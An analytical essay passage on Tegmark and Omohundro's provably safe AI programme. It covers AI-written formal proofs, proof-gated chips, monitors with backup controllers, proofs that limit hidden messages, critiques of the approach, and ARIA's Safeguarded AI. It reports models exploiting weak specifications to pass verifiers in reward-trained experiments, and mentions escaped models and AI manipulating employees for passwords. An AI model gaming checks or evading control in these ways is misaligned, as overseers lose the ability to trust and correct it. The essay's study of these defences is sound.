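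In his talk, Tegmark gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean for the main set of tasks. These rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language reached 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Dafny is easier partly because an automatic solver fills in routine steps. Verus, the Rust verifier, has to deal with machine-level details such as numbers too large for their storage, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics, not from software.

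Tegmark also reported that success on an easier task, adding a proof to existing Dafny code, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% again combines several models, whereas the 68% was a single model's score. The fairer comparison is with the best single model, which reached 89%, still a large improvement.

Models sometimes passed the checker without doing what people wanted. When the team inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained models with rewards for passing. The share of Dafny programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan filtered out the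 vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's errors, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly 10% of the reference specifications in two other benchmarks were defective. In one example the paper gives of a faulty specification, a program has to decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as 4, 1, 2, 3. A draft specification required only that the list be of this kind if the program answers yes, so a program that always answers no would meet it. The team's system catches such errors by testing the specification on examples before anyone writes the code. For each example, the system checks that the specification accepts the right answer and looks for a wrong answer that the specification would also accept.

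Tan also tested splitting proofs into parts. In Lean, a system that broke problems into subgoals and repaired failed attempts solved 69.2% of a small pilot set, while the same model using only direct repair solved 46.2%. Tan's early results on tasks from a real cryptographic library were weak.

### Proofs for real software

Results on real software came within months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs, and the proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). For comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating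 system.

Those existing tests solved much of the specification problem. Each test runs a library on some input and checks whether it crashes, so it already contains the simple requirement that the program must not crash. The tests became formal specifications automatically, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the compiled program fail. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. The Russian news site OpenNET gives further details in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

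The requirement is modest, since a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved a stronger property in one case, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method conforms to its published standard. This was possible because people had already written the standard.

The messaging app Signal is a harder case, because its users need privacy as well as software that doesn't crash. Tegmark said in 2025 that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were working on what would be the first formally verified messaging app. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the foundation, Signal and the organisation behind Lean announced this as a public project, Signal Shot, in April 2026. It aims to verify both the Signal protocol (the rules by which two phones agree on keys and encrypt messages) and the Rust code that implements it. The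 slides for Tegmark's *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026) divide the work into stages: first the protocols and individual functions separately, then the link between them, then how the parts work together. People write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. An undated progress page, Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, lists 43 of 84 specified functions as proved in a cryptographic library that Signal uses.

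Google DeepMind then did much of this in four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) gives proofs of several security properties for the machine code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read its earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which is more than anyone will read. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a formal description of how the processor carries out its instructions. That is a lot to review, but a team can do it.

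The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. When they ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that the proof could not be completed, according to a WIRED report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). This helps check the specifications, because overly weak ones might have let the old flaws pass. The central part of Signal's encryption now has a proof that reaches down to the machine code. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, so the app is not yet fully verified.

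### What the written code captures

These results are strong evidence for premise 4, that a proof can show that code meets a specification. Formal verification was rare for decades because proofs took so much work to write. They now take so much less that Tolmach and Klaus, writing for a verification company in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), think the bottleneck is now the specification and the choice of assumptions.

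The evidence for premise 3 is weaker. People wrote the 123 libraries and designed Signal's protocol, and AI proved properties of them, so none of this software was extracted from a trained network. In the vericoding benchmark the models did write the code, but a model that produces a verified sorting program may be repeating one from its training data, and the proof is valid either way. So far only methods like MIPS have turned a network's own algorithm into code, and only for very small networks.

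Tegmark could answer that the origin of the code doesn't matter, and for some tasks this is right. A specification can be far simpler than the method that meets it. For example, a person can define the shortest route on a map without knowing a fast way to find it. If a model discovers a better method, vericoding can turn it into software that people can trust, even if the model's own network works differently.

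It's much harder to see how this would work for the tasks where people most need neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro give translation, image generation and chatbots as examples where learned methods beat anything humans can code. Nobody has formally defined what makes a translation good, so there is no theorem to prove about its quality, only about side issues such as whether the program leaks the text. Training and MIPS use examples instead of a formal definition, but Michaud and colleagues could prove their adder correct only because they knew it was supposed to add.

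In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a more direct test of extraction. Researchers would train a network on the inputs and outputs of a known algorithm such as Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. An AI system would then have to recover the algorithm from the network. With today's language models the test would need an unpublished algorithm, because a model given a network that sorts lists could return Quicksort simply because it is a common sorting algorithm, without analyzing the network's internals.

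## Does proved code keep an AI system under control?

Premise 5 is that a system that meets its specification stays under human control. The main defence of this premise is *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which Tegmark and Omohundro published on 6 September 2023, seven weeks after the talk.

Part of the idea came from a talk that Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave at an MIT interpretability conference on 7 May. Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe AGI*, argued that existing methods for making AI follow human wishes are important but too "soft" to provide "hard" guarantees, and sketched a network of proven contracts that would protect people even from hostile AI. The joint paper combines this proposal with Tegmark's plan to rebuild what neural networks learn as proved code.

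### Chips that refuse unproved programs

The plan has three building blocks:

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis, for much simpler properties than AI safety.
- Provably compliant hardware is physical equipment proved to meet a specification, such as a lock that opens only for the right key.
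- A provable contract is a set of formal rules that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. It extends the "smart contracts" of blockchains, which release a payment only when coded conditions hold, to machines such as drones and chips.

In the proposed system, a developer submits a program and its proof to a chip. The chip's proof checker tests whether each step is valid and whether the conclusion matches the specification in the chip's contract. The chip runs only programs whose proofs pass this check, no matter who or what wrote the code. An AI system that rewrote itself would need a new proof before the new version could run. If sensors detect tampering, the chip erases its cryptographic keys. Other contracts govern how people may change the rules, for example by a vote.

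Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design software would output only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. Neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof. The chips running the AI would run only certified programs, so the group would have to get past the checks on all of these machines.

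### The "only path" argument

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than that such machines would be useful. The argument for it is short:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof.
2. Even the largest computers have a finite number of states.
3. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
4. A powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
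5. People therefore need technology whose safety has a proof.

In logic, a model is any situation that fits a given set of axioms. Suppose the axioms describe a door's lock but not what the door is made of. Even if the real door is steel, nobody can prove from these axioms that it will survive a kick, because in some models the door is cardboard. A proof can therefore be missing because the description is incomplete, even when the system has no flaw.

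Step 2 solves this problem for a digital machine that the axioms describe completely. One could in principle check every state and every input, and if there were no violation, the list of checks would prove it. Step 3 is therefore correct for such a machine.

However, no description of a physical chip is complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, acknowledges that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one known attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend proofs to the hardware, but their paper lists the necessary theory among its unsolved problems.

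The argument also assumes that people can find any proof that exists. Just 64 bytes of memory have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one by one is impossible. A system can be safe without having a safety proof short enough for anyone to write down. The paper recommends a practical solution, which is to design systems so that short proofs exist. But the lack of a known proof for a system that wasn't designed this way doesn't show that it is unsafe.

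Step 4 has the same gap on the attacker's side. A login protected by a 128-bit key has a violation in the strict sense, because an intruder might guess the key. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, so even a superintelligence has practically no chance of guessing the right one. Cryptographers generally prove only that an attacker with limited computing power will almost certainly fail, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend cryptography as the example to follow, yet in December 2023 Tegmark said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which do allow a lucky guess.

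The same section of the paper has a better argument. If a system is safe but nobody has written out the proof, people have to judge its safety from evidence, which a hostile AI could fake or manipulate. A proof checked by a trusted machine doesn't have this weakness. This is a good reason to prefer proofs wherever people can get them. It doesn't make them the only path, because the argument doesn't show that proofs can cover everything people care about.

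### A login and a molecule

Tegmark and Omohundro say it's quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In words, the specification might be:

for every sequence of inputs, if the computer grants access, the inputs include a valid credential

This sentence refers only to things inside the computer, so a proof about the code can settle it. Such a proof would be very useful because it would rule out any hidden way around the login. But it would not ensure that only the right people get in. If an AI system talks an employee into revealing a password, the computer will accept the password and let the system in, as specified. The paper includes a prediction that AI will manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail.

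The claim "This molecule is safe for humans" is much harder to prove. A formal version has to define harm and specify the dose and the people it covers. It also needs a model of human biology to connect the molecule with its effects. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would not be enough, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Those facts have to come from experiments, and a proof that uses them is only as reliable as they are.

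One can replace the hard specification with an easier one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a proof can show that the machine never makes anything on the list, but not that the list is complete. The terrorists in the example had an AI system design a new virus, which the list might not include.

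The same distinction applies to an AI system that is connected to other computers. Proving that its messages will do no damage would require a description of every machine that might receive them, including any undiscovered flaws. Proving the login property for the receiving machines is more realistic. That could have helped protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's escaped models, but it would not have put the models under anyone's control.

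### The case against guarantees

The most detailed critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes it at length and answers it point by point. Dickson's central objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, and such a model is always simplified and uncertain. Formal verification of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars showed that the code would run as designed, but it did not guarantee that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail.

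Dickson also raises the practical objection that a model of the physical world needs detailed data about its starting conditions. Another is that someone who receives a proof about a machine can't easily check that their machine matches the one described, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. AI is likely to help with writing proofs, but Dickson thinks the hardest steps are the earlier ones, modelling and specification, and that AI's help with those may come too late. Dickson therefore doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesisers or proofs that drones will never harm people, and is even more sceptical about a proof that people won't lose control of AI.

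In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the biology alone would take something like a thousand years of progress. AI has beaten many such estimates in mathematics, but biology, unlike theorem proving, requires a laboratory. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because people who used only such software would lose out to those with generally capable AI.

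Roman Yampolskiy's doubts are more general. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable even in principle, and argues that it isn't. A tic-tac-toe program is simple enough to verify completely, but for a superintelligence that improves itself, Yampolskiy thinks people can achieve "safer AI" at best, which is not enough when the risk is extinction.

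Yampolskiy and the "only path" paper thus agree that only a guarantee is good enough, but disagree about whether one is possible. If Yampolskiy is right, the paper's reasoning implies that nobody should build such AI. But their shared standard is too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is far better than one in ten, even though neither is a guarantee.

### From certainty to probability

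Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilities. Besides Tegmark and Omohundro, the seventeen authors include Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI and divide it into three components, each of which can be weaker or stronger:

| Component | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | A black-box simulator | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
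| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A formal account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Tests whether the AI meets the specification in the model | Improvised tests | A proof that people can read |

One system can mix levels. A self-driving car could have a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of pedestrians that covers a range of things they might do. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm can't happen.

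The paper gives a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. Suppose that a proof covers *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then:

probability that the specification holds ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guarantee is about 92% for a day but only about 7% for a month. These are lower limits, so the system may do much better, but they show why guarantees about the physical world tend to be short-lived. ε also has to come from data or judgement, because no proof inside the model can show how often the model is wrong.

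Martinez Suñe made a similar point in reply to Dickson, who had described the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. The correction is fair for the 2024 paper. Dickson's description fits the 2023 paper better, because there Tegmark and Omohundro promise control however intelligent the AI becomes. Their claim in the 2024 paper is more modest and easier to defend.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every harmful plan.

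A more convincing reply is that a model can be true without being exact. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The aim is a model that covers everything that might happen, even if it also covers things that won't. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would model whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus would be harmless in this respect, and one would not have to simulate a human body to show it. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

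Ammann admits that this is beyond current capabilities. It is still a much smaller task than simulating a body for years, so it weakens Dickson's objection. But the property is also narrower. A virus that passes the test might still destroy crops, and the test doesn't cover poisons. A critic commenting on Ammann's post called the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

Ammann adds safeguards for when the model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they diverge. The proof then only has to show that the advanced AI never puts the system in a state from which the backup can't recover. The same critic liked the monitoring but objected that anyone who believed in the guarantee wouldn't need it. Even a valid proof depends on the model's assumptions, though, and a monitor can reveal that one of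 them is false.

Proofs can also guard against hidden messages in the AI's answers. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. Few questions outside mathematics and engineering have a single correct answer, so requiring such proofs would rule out most of what people now use AI for.

Ammann acknowledges that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. It is meant for AI that could manipulate people or copy itself to other machines, but not for AI that could discover and exploit new laws of physics. One commenter asked how to model human psychology this way or, failing that, what share of valuable work would remain if the AI did only tasks with provable answers. For premise 5, this means people can keep a system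 under control while they confine it to well-understood tasks and check everything it sends out, which falls far short of controlling any superintelligence.

### What ARIA's programme has shown

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the approach since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Ammann leads it now. ARIA originally planned to show AI doing valuable work in physical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

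Most of this plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a second round of projects in physical settings and made cybersecurity its focus. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

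In cybersecurity, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann recounts this in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's updated programme thesis of May 2026. The evidence from physical settings is thinner. One team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, but in mid-2026 ARIA described it as still building and testing systems with industrial partners.

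ARIA attributes the change to urgency, not to a failure to model the physical world, so the change doesn't refute guarantees that depend on such models. The programme has moved towards problems like the login, where people can write the specification. Ammann still lists one of Dickson's objections as an open challenge: how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in question.

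### A law modelled on drug approval

Tegmark's December 2023 call for a ban on AGI without safety bounds follows from this idea. He compared the ban to the rule against selling drugs without figures on how many people will suffer side effects. He thought his proposal was easier to defend because his group had already extracted its binary adder and proved it correct. The adder is weak support, because everyone agrees on what addition should do, whereas a law on AGI would need a measure of harm for a system that can do almost anything. For now, the proposal would in effect ban all AGI, which Tegmark might well accept.

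The larger problem is enforcement. Tegmark and Omohundro want it to be automatic, with every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware required to ensure that the hardware runs only code that comes with a proof of compliance. Chip makers, cloud companies and governments everywhere would have to adopt the rule, and someone would have to replace or lock the powerful chips already in use. Tegmark and Omohundro describe in their paper how the weights of a Meta language model leaked within a week, and warn that people can run open models on any hardware they can get.

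The comparison with drugs fails here because a country that bans an unsafe drug protects its own patients even if other countries sell it, but an AI system running abroad can attack over the internet. Tegmark's argument for premise 1 also works against him, because if competition pushes companies and armies to hand decisions to AI, it will push governments to leave their own chips unlocked.

Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Chips are the most practical place to start controlling AI, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But ARIA's experience is discouraging. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and ARIA says rapid progress disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.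 The agency now concentrates on protecting critical systems from such AI, which a country can do without waiting for others to lock their chips.
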